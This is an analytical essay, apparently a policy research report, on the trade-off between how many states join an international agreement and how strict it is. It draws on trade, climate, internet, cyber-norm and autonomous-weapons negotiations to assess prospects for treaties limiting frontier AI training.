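Gilligan illustrates this with five states. Four have an ideal level of 1 for themselves, and the fifth, reluctant state has an ideal level of 2. The table compares a treaty among all five with one that excludes the reluctant state.

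| Level of pollution | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Each of the other three keen states | 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Total | 6 | 3.00 | 1.44 |

(These levels follow from Gilligan's formulas. The article prints totals of 3.47 and 2.18, apparently because the calculation dropped a 1 from a denominator, but the pattern is the same.)

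The wider treaty is deeper. When the reluctant state cuts its pollution, the other members become better off than they need to be to stay in the treaty, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts. Each of those cuts benefits all the other members, so the proposer can then ask for a little more. Gilligan proves that in this model adding a member never raises the pollution of any existing member except the proposer, whose pollution may rise slightly.

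If a treaty must set one level for everybody, that level becomes a weighted average of what its members want. Sometimes no single level is acceptable to all of them, and the only possible treaty leaves out the heaviest polluters.

Gilligan's historical examples fit the theory. The GATT began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies then. It let each country keep its own tariffs, and nobody tried to exclude protectionist countries such as India. The European Union, by contrast, sometimes needs a single policy. A currency union has one money supply, and when governments planned the euro they discussed letting a "hard core" go first. The common external tariff forced some members of the European Community to raise their duties on American frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated in the "Chicken War".

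The model has a large gap, which Gilligan acknowledges. The reluctant state would be better off outside the treaty and signs only because the model requires every invited state to accept. This requirement rules out the free-riding that opt-in coalitions encourage.

### What happened to trade as the GATT and WTO grew

Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge note in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (2021) that the few studies comparing agreements at their creation found little sign of a trade-off, which is what Gilligan would expect. They suspected that a trade-off might appear later, as an institution added members.

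To find out, they estimated how much membership of the GATT, and then of the WTO, increased trade between members, and whether this benefit shrank as total membership grew. They used a gravity model, the standard tool for this, so called because trade, like gravity, increases with size (here, of the economies) and decreases with distance. Their main dataset has 681,086 observations, each recording what one country imported from another in one year between 1948 and 2012. The model removes the effects of anything constant about a pair of countries, such as distance or a shared language, and anything particular to either country in a given year, such as a recession.

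The effect of joint membership on trade shrank as the GATT and the WTO grew. When the GATT had ten members, in mid-1948, joint membership raised trade by about 20%. By about 1964, when it had around 60 members, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The WTO began in 1995 with 98 members, by one count, and joint membership raised trade by nearly 50%. By 2005, when it had about 148 members, that effect was no longer measurable either. Regional and bilateral trade agreements, most of which have far fewer members, raised trade by about 50% on average.

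The result for the GATT depends on the method. Under a stricter method that also counts pairs of countries that do not trade, the GATT had no measurable benefit at any membership size. Under a more generous method, its benefit shrank as membership grew but never disappeared. The WTO's benefit faded under all three methods.

Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making. Members could not agree to ban newer kinds of trade barrier, so governments that had cut tariffs could protect their industries in other ways. Consensus also weakened enforcement, because the losing country could block a GATT ruling. They cite figures showing that defendants complied fully with only two fifths of rulings and ignored nearly a third. The WTO removed the losing country's veto over rulings but kept consensus for new agreements, and its members abandoned their main round of talks in 2015 after 14 years.

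This is better evidence than anecdotes about large meetings, but it is weaker than the number of observations implies. In any given year, the WTO's membership count is the same for every pair of countries, so the study in effect follows two institutions over 65 years. Membership grew in most of those years, and so did many other things that affect trade. The published version, Bearce and Eldredge's *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, adds a control for each institution's age. The decline remains, though it becomes less steep for the WTO.

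A falling average also has two possible explanations. The founding members may have cooperated less with each other as others joined, which would be a true trade-off. Or they may have cooperated as much as before while the newcomers, who had promised less, lowered the average. The second would be no reason to keep anyone out, and it is roughly what Gilligan's model would predict if late joiners are reluctant. The main results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

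The most damaging veto came from the United States, a founding member of the GATT. It repeatedly blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which needs three to hear a case and had one by December 2019. The United States would have had this veto even if the organization had only ten members.

The more serious risk may be that consensus drives away a member the others need. Goldstein and Sykes argue that American support for the WTO eroded partly because of consensus and the "single undertaking", which makes members accept a whole package of agreements or none of it. They also blame an activist appeals body, and describe the result under Trump as an informal exit. An AI agreement that lost the United States or China in this way would lose much of its coverage.

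### First agreements and follow-ups

*The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* (Chacha and Nussipov, 2021) examined 234 such agreements. When a group of states made its first agreement, larger groups made shallower ones. Group size made no such difference when a group that already had an agreement negotiated another, or when a regional bloc made a deal with an outsider.

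They attribute the first exception to members learning how to cooperate through an initial pact. In the second, the bloc has already settled its internal differences, so the talks resemble a negotiation between two countries.

A modest first AI agreement might therefore be worth having even if it did little by itself. But the finding is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because groups choose whether to negotiate again. Those whose first pact failed, or whose members disliked each other's demands, are less likely to try. Groups that produce follow-up agreements may have been more capable of deep cooperation from the start.

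Selection can also mislead in the other direction. Governments may try to include everyone only when they expect a problem to be easy. Wide agreements would then look shallow even if the extra members had done no harm. Or governments may invite many states because the potential gains are large, which would make wide agreements look deep for reasons unrelated to their breadth. Following one institution over time, as Bearce and colleagues do, avoids comparing easy problems with hard ones, but makes it hard to separate the effect of new members from the effects of other changes over the same period.

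### Depth on paper and in behaviour

Researchers also measure depth in different ways. Some count the requirements in an agreement's text. Fontagné, Rocha and colleagues (2022) sorted 278 trade agreements into groups according to 910 kinds of provision in 18 policy areas, then estimated how much each group increased trade. From these estimates, they calculated that deepening existing agreements could raise world trade by 5% and world GDP by 1%. So written provisions do seem to affect trade.

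An agreement's obligations do not always matter as much as its text suggests. *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, by Baccini, Dür and Elsig, shows that deeper trade agreements also tend to be more flexible, although the link is weaker for democracies. Governments may need that flexibility before they will sign a demanding text. Counting the obligations but not the exceptions would therefore lead to an overestimate of how much an agreement changed behaviour.

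The two measures can move in opposite directions. Successive rounds of GATT talks added commitments on paper, while GATT's estimated effect on trade fell as more countries joined. The same could happen with an AI treaty if its members kept adding capability thresholds but could not agree on who would test the models. The text would get longer and stricter every few years, but developers might change very little.

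### One threshold for everyone

A single capability threshold is an identical policy in Gilligan's sense. A state that wants a looser threshold can get one only if every other state gets it too, so including more states can make the agreement shallower.

Adding a member need not make an agreement shallower. States without frontier developers have little reason to object to the threshold itself. If they object to inspections or fear losing a data-centre investor, the other parties can give them different duties without changing the threshold. Developer states might have to test their models and stop training at the threshold, while other states report large data centres and prevent the re-export of chips. Excusing a country with no large data centres from inspections would leave the developer states' duties unchanged.

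Different thresholds for different developer states are harder to defend. In Gilligan's treaty, the reluctant polluter gets a looser limit than the others, which works because every cut in pollution does some good. If one sufficiently dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, the most dangerous model anyone builds matters most. In the table above, the treaty with all five states reduces total pollution by 76% but the highest level from any one state by only 56%. If only that highest level mattered, the keen states' cuts would help only by persuading the reluctant state to cut too.

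Rivalry between developer states could bring back the trade-off between breadth and depth, even in a treaty that allows different levels. In Gilligan's model, the level a state would choose for itself does not depend on what the others do. But a government that fears falling behind in AI would probably want a looser limit once its rival had one, and companies might move their training to wherever the threshold was loosest. A concession to one developer state could then spread to the others.

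For limits meant to prevent a catastrophe, states with frontier developers probably need the same threshold, or something close to it, and the least willing of them will strongly influence where it is set. Adding other states should not make this worse if their duties are separate and they have no veto over the threshold.

Limits on everyday misuse are more like limits on pollution. If one country bans AI impersonation outright and another only requires a label, the stricter ban still protects some people, and it may be reasonable to let the second country keep its weaker rule so that it joins the agreement.

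### How far trade resembles AI

Trade is largely an exchange between pairs of countries. If one WTO member breaks its promises, the others can keep trading with each other and retain most of the benefit. But a limit on frontier AI training fails for everyone if a single developer ignores it and causes the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

A country can also charge one tariff to its friends and another to everyone else. Members of a trade agreement can therefore deny its benefits to outsiders and punish a member that cheats without hurting each other much. Gilligan contrasts this with biological weapons, where a state has a single stockpile and cannot vary its size for different countries. Safety from an AI catastrophe cannot be limited to members either. If the United States and China stopped training dangerous models, every other country would be safer whether or not it had signed. Governments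 can still withhold chips or access to models, but they would have to build these incentives into an AI agreement, whereas a trade agreement has them from the start.

The threat of punishment may also be less effective for AI limits than for trade. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, a country that cheats gains for one period and is then punished for many. A developer state might expect cheating on an AI limit to give it a lasting lead, or the model it built in secret might cause harm before anyone could respond. Countries would then have to rely on verification before the fact for much of the compliance that retaliation secures in trade.

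These differences all make AI the harder case, but the interests of the extra members make it easier. Every country in the WTO has farmers or manufacturers it would like to protect, so each new member brings its own reasons to resist deeper commitments. Most countries that might join a limit on frontier training have no frontier AI industry to protect. The trade evidence therefore probably exaggerates the harm they would do by joining, and it is of little use for judging the harm from a single developer state that stays out.

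Shallow agreements may also be more acceptable in trade than in AI. *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2026) shows formally that it can be efficient to negotiate only about tariffs and market access and leave domestic standards to each government, even when great powers are rivals. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of tariffs, which governments can limit while leaving domestic rules alone. The danger to other countries comes from what a developer state allows at home, so an agreement that left this to each government would not cover the main thing it was supposed to control.

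The lesson about enforcement applies more easily to AI agreements. If members had to agree by consensus that a developer had crossed a capability threshold, the accused state could block the finding, as the losers of GATT disputes did. It could do this even in an agreement with two members, but with 150 it could also look for an ally to block the finding for it.

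## What climate and internet negotiations show

Climate talks are a closer test of the loosening argument than trade talks, because a stable climate, like safety from dangerous AI, benefits even states that sign nothing. Climate talks also include dozens of poor and low-lying countries that emit very little and want strict limits on large emitters. The tightening argument assumes that states without frontier developers are in much the same position.

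Internet talks also resemble AI talks in that American companies and institutions dominated the early internet, and governments elsewhere wanted more say over it. If wider negotiations always produced weaker limits, both sets of talks should show it.

### Why the climate convention has no voting rule

Almost every state belongs to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments signed in 1992. Its 198 parties meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP) and adopt decisions by consensus, although they never agreed to work this way. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) traces the practice to a dispute before the first COP, in Berlin in 1995.

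The secretariat had modelled its draft rules of procedure on those of other environmental treaties. Draft rule 42 would have let the parties decide by a two-thirds majority vote as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, objected. Small island states and Germany had already proposed protocols with binding emission targets for developed countries, and the oil exporters wanted to be able to block such protocols. Lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry advised them. During meetings, the lobbyists passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates and whispered in their ears, until the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

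Like the oil exporters, donor countries wanted a veto. The donors, especially the United States and France, insisted on consensus for decisions about money, because recipients could otherwise outvote them. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including those about money, which the donors were certain to refuse. The convention allowed the parties to adopt rules of procedure only by consensus, so they could not end the deadlock by voting.

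The parties have applied the draft rules ever since, except for rule 42, which the UNFCCC secretariat printed in bold to mark the exception. The rules are still on the agenda of every COP. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties also failed to reach consensus on a separate agenda item about how they make decisions, and postponed it to the next session.

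This history makes it harder to blame consensus for weak climate agreements. The states that wanted the weakest limits also helped secure the consensus rule, so their influence may explain both the rule and the weak agreements.

The parties have never agreed on what consensus means. The president of each COP decides whether an objection counts, and Depledge's examples show how much these decisions have varied.

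| Conference | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries | The parties did not adopt the Copenhagen Accord |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | The president overruled the objection |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine | The president ignored Russia's request to speak |
| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua | The president ignored its request to speak |
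| Katowice, 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States | The parties did not "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming |
| Glasgow, 2021 | Mainly China, India and South Africa | The parties weakened the wording on coal |

A small state that objects alone can't rely on its veto. Power does not explain every case, since Russia lost at Doha and six countries with little power won at Copenhagen. But in practice the rule has been closer to "all but one" than to strict unanimity. In the invented example with five developer states, that difference raised the limit from 10 to 30. It also means admitting a hundred small states does not add a hundred usable vetoes.

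### From binding targets to self-set pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 does not fit the loosening argument well. More than 150 countries negotiated it by consensus, yet it set binding emission targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets and so gave up little by agreeing. Each industrialised country negotiated its own target. The European Community had to cut its emissions by 8% from 1990 levels, while Australia could increase its own by 8%.

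Keeping those countries in was harder. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, Canada withdrew, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The countries that accepted binding targets for that period produced less than 15% of the world's emissions. The amendment containing these targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

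At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, governments tried to negotiate the next climate agreement. Fewer than thirty leaders worked on the Copenhagen Accord, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled its main terms among themselves. Under the accord, countries would list their own pledges, with no legal duty to keep them. Six countries opposed it in the final session, and the conference "took note" of it rather than adopting it.

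A small group of large emitters had made the Copenhagen Accord weak before most delegations saw it, and the wider membership could only deny it formal status. Tuvalu, one of the six objectors, opposed it because it was too weak. A year later in Cancún, the parties adopted much of its content over the objection of Bolivia, which also wanted something stricter.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the self-set pledges and put them in a treaty that almost every state joined. Each party must submit a plan for its own emissions every five years, but it chooses the target and has no legal duty to meet it. Because each party can have a different policy, Paris meets Gilligan's condition for a wide agreement that need not be shallow. But in Gilligan's model a treaty also assigns each state a level and the members punish any state that exceeds it, and Paris does neither.

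Thompson and Verdier (2010) explain in *Multi-Lateralisms* why governments might want to combine a single treaty with terms tailored to each country. A treaty that offers every country the same incentives has to offer enough to attract the one with the highest costs, so the others get more than they need. Separate deals avoid this waste but take much more negotiating. A single treaty with tailored terms is a compromise between the two, though in the Paris Agreement each government tailored its own terms.

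Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, model the Paris Agreement as purely voluntary. In the version they use for an experiment, each country can keep 5 units or make a contribution that gives every country, including itself, 2 units. If ten countries played, each would get 20 units if all contributed and 5 if none did. But whatever the others do, a country is 3 units better off keeping its 5 units. Real governments have other reasons to cut emissions, such as cleaner air and cheap solar power, so the model underestimates what they will do. It still shows why a long list of members is weak evidence of deep commitments when the members choose their own duties.

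### A weaker word on coal and a text that strict states refused

At the 2021 climate talks in Glasgow, the draft decision called for a "phaseout" of coal. After objections in the closing session, delegates changed the word to "phase down". A country can phase down coal by burning a tenth less of it, without ever stopping.

This was clearly dilution, but the number of states negotiating probably did not cause it. China and India burned about two thirds of the world's coal, so any useful agreement on coal would have had to include them. The next year, a delegate from Bangladesh complained that consensus was producing "lowest common denominator" outcomes.

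The wording has also become stricter under the same rule. The Glasgow decision was the first from a COP to mention coal, and in 2023 the parties agreed in Dubai on a "transition away" from fossil fuels. Progress then stopped, and at Belém in 2025 the parties could not agree to include a roadmap for this transition in the final decision, so Brazil, the host, pursued it as a voluntary initiative.

The 2026 climate conference in Antalya ended without an overarching decision, for the first time since 2009. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), Russia and a group of OPEC members led by Saudi Arabia blocked any mention of fossil fuels. More than 130 parties then refused a text that didn't mention fossil fuels.

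Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group, blame the European Union for the collapse. They say that many developing countries were willing to accept the text and that groups with more than 100 members did not support the roadmap. Refusing the text is not the same as supporting the roadmap, but the two counts are hard to reconcile when the convention has 198 parties. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) names only the EU, the UK and "several climate-vulnerable nations" as rejecting the text.

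Whatever the number, states that wanted a stricter text blocked a weaker one. The one-dimensional model does not predict this, because in that model a strict state prefers a loose limit to none. They probably blocked it because the default in Antalya was better than nothing. Without a new decision, the 2023 wording still stood and the parties could try again a year later. A decision that omitted fossil fuels and gave carbon capture a large role could have looked like a retreat.

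Voluntary coalitions also produced weak wording. Around 80 countries pledged in Antalya to work towards getting 35% of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035. The EU joined even though the pledge does not require the electricity to be clean.

### How vulnerable countries won the 1.5°C goal

In 2009 most large emitters treated 2°C as the limit for warming. Low-lying countries such as Tuvalu and the Maldives could lose most of their land at that level. The Alliance of Small Island States, which has about forty members, called for a limit of 1.5°C, and more than 100 countries came to support it. The Copenhagen Accord referred to 2°C instead, but it also provided for a review by 2015 that would consider 1.5°C, and the parties confirmed this plan in Cancún.

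The review gave the islands a chance to change other governments' minds. Between 2013 and 2015, delegates questioned dozens of scientists about the two levels of warming. The final report concluded that governments should not think of 2°C as safe, and that less warming would be better. The islands could now cite findings from a process that their opponents had agreed to.

They also found allies. In 2015 Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, began holding private meetings with ministers from rich and poor countries. During the Paris conference these ministers announced a "High Ambition Coalition", which included the EU and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States and Brazil soon joined.

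The coalition split the usual bloc of developing countries. China, India and Saudi Arabia stayed outside it, but they could no longer present a stricter goal as a demand by rich countries on poor ones. The British government had been similarly isolated over the European power plant directive, but in that case the other governments had paid its allies, whereas de Brum had little money to offer.

The final agreement commits the parties to holding warming "well below" 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. A group of states with almost no emissions and little power tightened a global goal under consensus, against the initial wishes of much larger states. The simplest version of the loosening argument cannot explain this, but Underdal's version can because he allowed for persuasion and political pressure.

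The vulnerable countries also made concessions. They obtained a separate article on "loss and damage", meaning harm from climate change that countries cannot avoid or adapt to, but at the insistence of the United States and other rich countries, the accompanying decision states that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation.

National duties did not become as strict as the goal. A temperature goal applies to the whole world without setting any country's cuts, so a government could accept 1.5°C without accepting a particular share of the reductions. The large emitters still had a veto over those shares and used it. In the final draft, developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. The American delegation insisted on "should" to avoid a vote in the Senate, and the secretariat read the change out as a technical correction.

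Governments knew their pledges fell short of the goal. They noted in the decision adopting the Paris Agreement that the pledges would lead to emissions of about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, while even a 2°C path required about 40 billion.

The goal still had some effect. The parties asked the UN's climate science panel for a report on 1.5°C, and in 2018 the panel published one that made the case for much faster emissions cuts. In 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion that Vanuatu had campaigned for. The court treated 1.5°C as the parties' primary goal and said they did not have unlimited discretion over their pledges. But emissions did not fall fast enough. European Parliament Research notes that by November 2026 the UN Environment Programme had judged that the world would inevitably exceed 1.5°C.

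The islands had therefore tightened the treaty's aim without tightening the limit on any country. An AI treaty could have the same problem if it declared that no AI system should escape human control but let each developer state choose its own capability thresholds.

### The World Summit and a forum that takes no decisions

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The most difficult dispute was about the domain name system, which lets computers find a website from its name. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, managed the system under American government oversight. China, Brazil, Iran and others wanted an international body to take over this role.

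The United States refused. It would keep its role if the talks failed, so it could wait. The governments left the arrangement in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where officials, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy. Afnic, which manages France's domain names, notes that the forum has no formal decision-making power.

Anyone can take part in the forum, and it limits nobody. Many of its supporters consider this an advantage. At the UN in 2025, the Internet Society, an organisation that promotes an open internet, called it "open, non-binding, and inclusive by design", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). Supporters of this kind doubted that governments should be making treaties about the internet at all, so they were not settling for a weak agreement because they couldn't get a strict one.

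### What happened when states voted in Dubai

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, normally decides by consensus. In December 2012 it held a conference in Dubai for its members to update a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* reports 1,275 proposals and delegates from 151 states.

Russia, China and many developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in running the internet. The United States and European governments did not want the treaty to cover the internet at all. The chair tried to satisfy both sides with a package, described in *WCIT* (2012) by EDRi, the European digital rights network. The internet would be mentioned only in a non-binding resolution, not in the treaty. The package also contained a sentence on human rights and a statement that the treaty did not cover the content of communications.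 EDRi thought the package "just about acceptable" as a compromise.

The package collapsed in two steps. Late one night the chair asked for a show of name plates to get a "sense of the room", then declared the internet resolution adopted. Several delegations protested that this amounted to a vote. Iran later called a formal vote on adding a right for states to access telecommunications services, which some Western governments saw as a way to legitimise state control of the internet. The addition passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions.

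Only 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the new treaty did so, according to *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution* (Ermert, 2012). The other 55 could keep to the old rules. They included the United States, Japan and much of the EU, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. The new treaty entered into force in 2015 without them.

The majority got the text it wanted but lost the country where the largest internet companies were based, which is the problem that the model of opt-in treaties predicts. Reforms to the climate talks could run into the same problem. Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* suggests letting a large majority, such as seven eighths of the parties, adopt decisions. It argues that this would almost certainly have produced much stronger language at recent COPs.

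That seems right, and the Iranian amendment would have failed under such a rule, since only 70% of the votes cast for or against it were in favor. But stronger language would not have forced China or India to burn less coal. A voting rule is more useful for sending a signal than for imposing a duty, because an outvoted state can ignore the signal or stay out of the treaty.

The Dubai negotiations also show that it can be hard to say which side wants the stricter limit. The new treaty asked governments to act against bulk unsolicited messages and to make networks secure. Supporters could see these clauses as limits on harmful activity, but critics thought they would loosen the limits on governments by giving them an excuse for censorship and surveillance.

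### Small and large groups on cyber norms

The UN's talks on cyberattacks allow a rough comparison between small and large negotiations. According to DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, a few selected states discussed the subject for many years in Groups of Governmental Experts. Each of the six groups had 15 to 25 members and needed consensus. Four produced reports, but the 2004–05 group failed, as did the 2016–17 group, which could not agree on how international law applied to cyber operations.

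The UN also opened the subject to all its members in two working groups, which ran from 2019 to 2021 and from 2021 to 2025. Both adopted final reports by consensus. The small groups did not do better, which suggests that adding states does not always make agreement harder.

Two successes are weak evidence, and the larger groups could endorse existing norms without having to write them. A group of 20 states had already written eleven voluntary norms in 2015, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure. Starting with a small group may have helped, as it does in the model of Downs and colleagues.

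The second working group gave up a lot to reach agreement. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) describes how the final report left out earlier language affirming that international law applies in cyberspace. The report also left out a voluntary checklist for carrying out the norms and a reference to a Red Cross resolution on protecting civilians. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, wonders whether the result was "simply the lowest common denominator".

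The least willing party in these talks is hard to identify. Russia, Iran and their allies wanted a new binding treaty on cyberspace. Western governments wanted states to follow existing law, including the laws of war, and feared that a new treaty would weaken it. According to an article from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the chair balanced the two camps by removing language that each wanted.

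A proposal for a permanent subgroup on international law also failed. European states and the United States worried that others would use it to promote a treaty, while several African states wanted a place to continue the discussion. Russia would look strict and the Western states loose if strictness meant favoring binding law over voluntary norms, but many Western governments would consider themselves strict if it meant how well the rules protected civilians.

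Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, find several reasons why the second group did not achieve more. Delegates disagreed about whether to write new rules or apply existing ones, wars made the talks harder, and many states were cautious about their sovereignty. None of these problems depends mainly on the number of states. Dominioni and Persi Paoli credit the chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, with helping states agree by taking proposals step by step and sending questions before each session.

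Although its report was weak, the group achieved one lasting result, a permanent UN body on cybersecurity where states can keep negotiating. The body held its first substantive session in July 2026.

### More participants and a different agenda

Wider participation changed what governments talked about. The number of states that spoke in the second cyber group rose from 77 in the first session to 88 in the last, with the largest increase among African states. According to Dominioni and Persi Paoli, delegates mentioned capacity-building, meaning help with skills, institutions and equipment, in at least 40% of statements on three or more of the group's six agenda items.

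This makes sense for a country with little protection against cyberattacks. A rule against attacking hospitals is more useful to a government that can detect such attacks. Capacity-building might make a limit more effective, but not stricter.

The UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit, which ended in December 2025, shows the same change. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) covers internet governance, the cost of broadband, digital payments, local languages, online violence against women and training in AI. The spread of the internet helps explain this range of topics. The share of people online rose from about 15% in 2005 to 74% in 2025, but was still only 23% in low-income countries.

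The review made the Internet Governance Forum permanent but still gave it no power to bind anyone. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* explains that the forum's mandate previously had to be renewed. Digital Watch's transcript puts the expected cost of the changes at about $1.4 million, including six UN posts.

Governments reached this agreement by consensus, though any could have called a vote in the General Assembly. Many stated their disagreements instead. The United States said it had "serious reservations" about international governance of the internet and dissociated itself from parts of the text, including the references to a scientific panel on AI. Saudi Arabia objected to language on gender-based violence. India regretted that the text did not mention "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that richer countries should do more.

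These positions did not fall on a single scale. India wanted heavier duties for rich countries and more money for poor ones, while the United States wanted to keep international bodies out of the subject and disliked references to disinformation because it feared limits on speech. A request for funding may make a text longer, more expensive and more useful without tightening or loosening any of its limits. But new subjects also give governments more to disagree about and more concessions to trade.

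### What AI limits share with each case

Limits on frontier training have more in common with the climate case, because a few countries control most of the activity and the rest would share in the harm. Frontier training is much more concentrated, though, since China and the United States produce nearly all frontier models but only a little over two fifths of the world's carbon dioxide. Every country burns some fossil fuels and so has something to lose from a strict climate limit, while most have no frontier training to give up.

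Saudi Arabia, though, has fought harder against strict climate texts than many countries that emit more, because it sells the oil that others burn. A country that builds no frontier AI could likewise oppose limits on it if that country sold chips or energy to the developers or hosted their data centres.

Pledges that each country sets for itself are riskier for AI than for climate, because the loosest capability threshold could matter more than all the others. A campaign like the one for 1.5°C would also be harder to run for AI, because governments have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The island states that campaigned for 1.5°C could rely on decades of climate research and on temperature, a single number that scientists can measure.

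Limits on uses of AI have more in common with the internet case. A ban on AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could protect voters or give a government an excuse to silence its critics. More participants would bring more views about whether disinformation or censorship was the real danger, so the Dubai dispute could easily happen again. Cyber norms and limits on the military use of AI have a further problem in common, which is that governments are restricting their own armed forces and intelligence agencies. Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, looks to the cyber talks for lessons on military AI, including ways for states to build confidence in one another.

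Both kinds of AI limit depend on American companies, as the internet does, and the American government has already objected to international governance of AI. States without frontier developers could outvote it in a forum that allows voting, but they should expect the United States to stay outside the resulting treaty, as it did in Dubai. They will also ask for training, computing power and access to models, as they asked for help with cybersecurity. Developer states could grant these requests in return for support for a loose limit or help in enforcing a strict one.

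## Autonomous weapons: a majority for binding rules under a consensus procedure

The talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are about AI itself, while climate and internet talks only resemble negotiations over AI. The CCW talks also come closer than any others so far to testing the loosening and tightening arguments together. Most participating governments want binding rules, a few military powers do not, and each of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

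### From expert meetings to a draft text

Governments held informal expert meetings on these weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, which has met each year since.

In 2021 the parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in UN, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so both sides could keep working without settling their main disagreement.

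The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate from this draft. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The draft lost content as it gained supporters. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned other delegations against a "consensus spree" of deletions. The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report on the official documents, summarises them. Under these elements, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit target types and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to deactivate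 the weapons where feasible. People remain responsible for using the weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the group had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict, and had only restated general principles of the laws of war. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had broad support but was not included in the final text.

The elements also cover only weapons that can kill. Reaching Critical Will, a project that monitors disarmament talks, warned in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that keeping the word "lethal" could leave other autonomous weapons unregulated. It added that the states defending the word were the ones that claimed to need autonomous weapons for their security.

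### A week without an agenda

The parties opened their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. They had to decide what the group would do next, but Russia began by blocking the agenda.

The dispute was about the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted to confine all observers, including campaigners, to one slot at the end of the day. If any party complained that an observer was being political, the whole slot would end. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States, the other main opponent of a treaty, also objected to Russia's conditions.

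Russia had used this tactic before. In 2024 it forced the parties to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 annual meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Days before the Review Conference, two other CCW meetings, one on mines and one on explosive remnants of war, had ended without adopting their agendas.

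The Review Conference also never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who complained that the whole week was informal and that the parties could not review the convention. The parties still decided everything by consensus. Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement".

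The veto over limits on weapons also gave Russia leverage in an unrelated dispute. More states can bring more such disputes to a negotiation, so a wide negotiation could fail even if every newcomer wanted a strict limit. In this case, though, Russia and the EU's members would have been in almost any serious talks on weapons.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Delegations could still state their positions in informal meetings. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), puts the figure at about 100 and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

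The United States had also objected under President Biden. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a State Department spokesman who said it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument. In a working paper for the 2026 conference, the American government argued that states could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. According to Jurist, Russia argued that the laws of war already covered these weapons.

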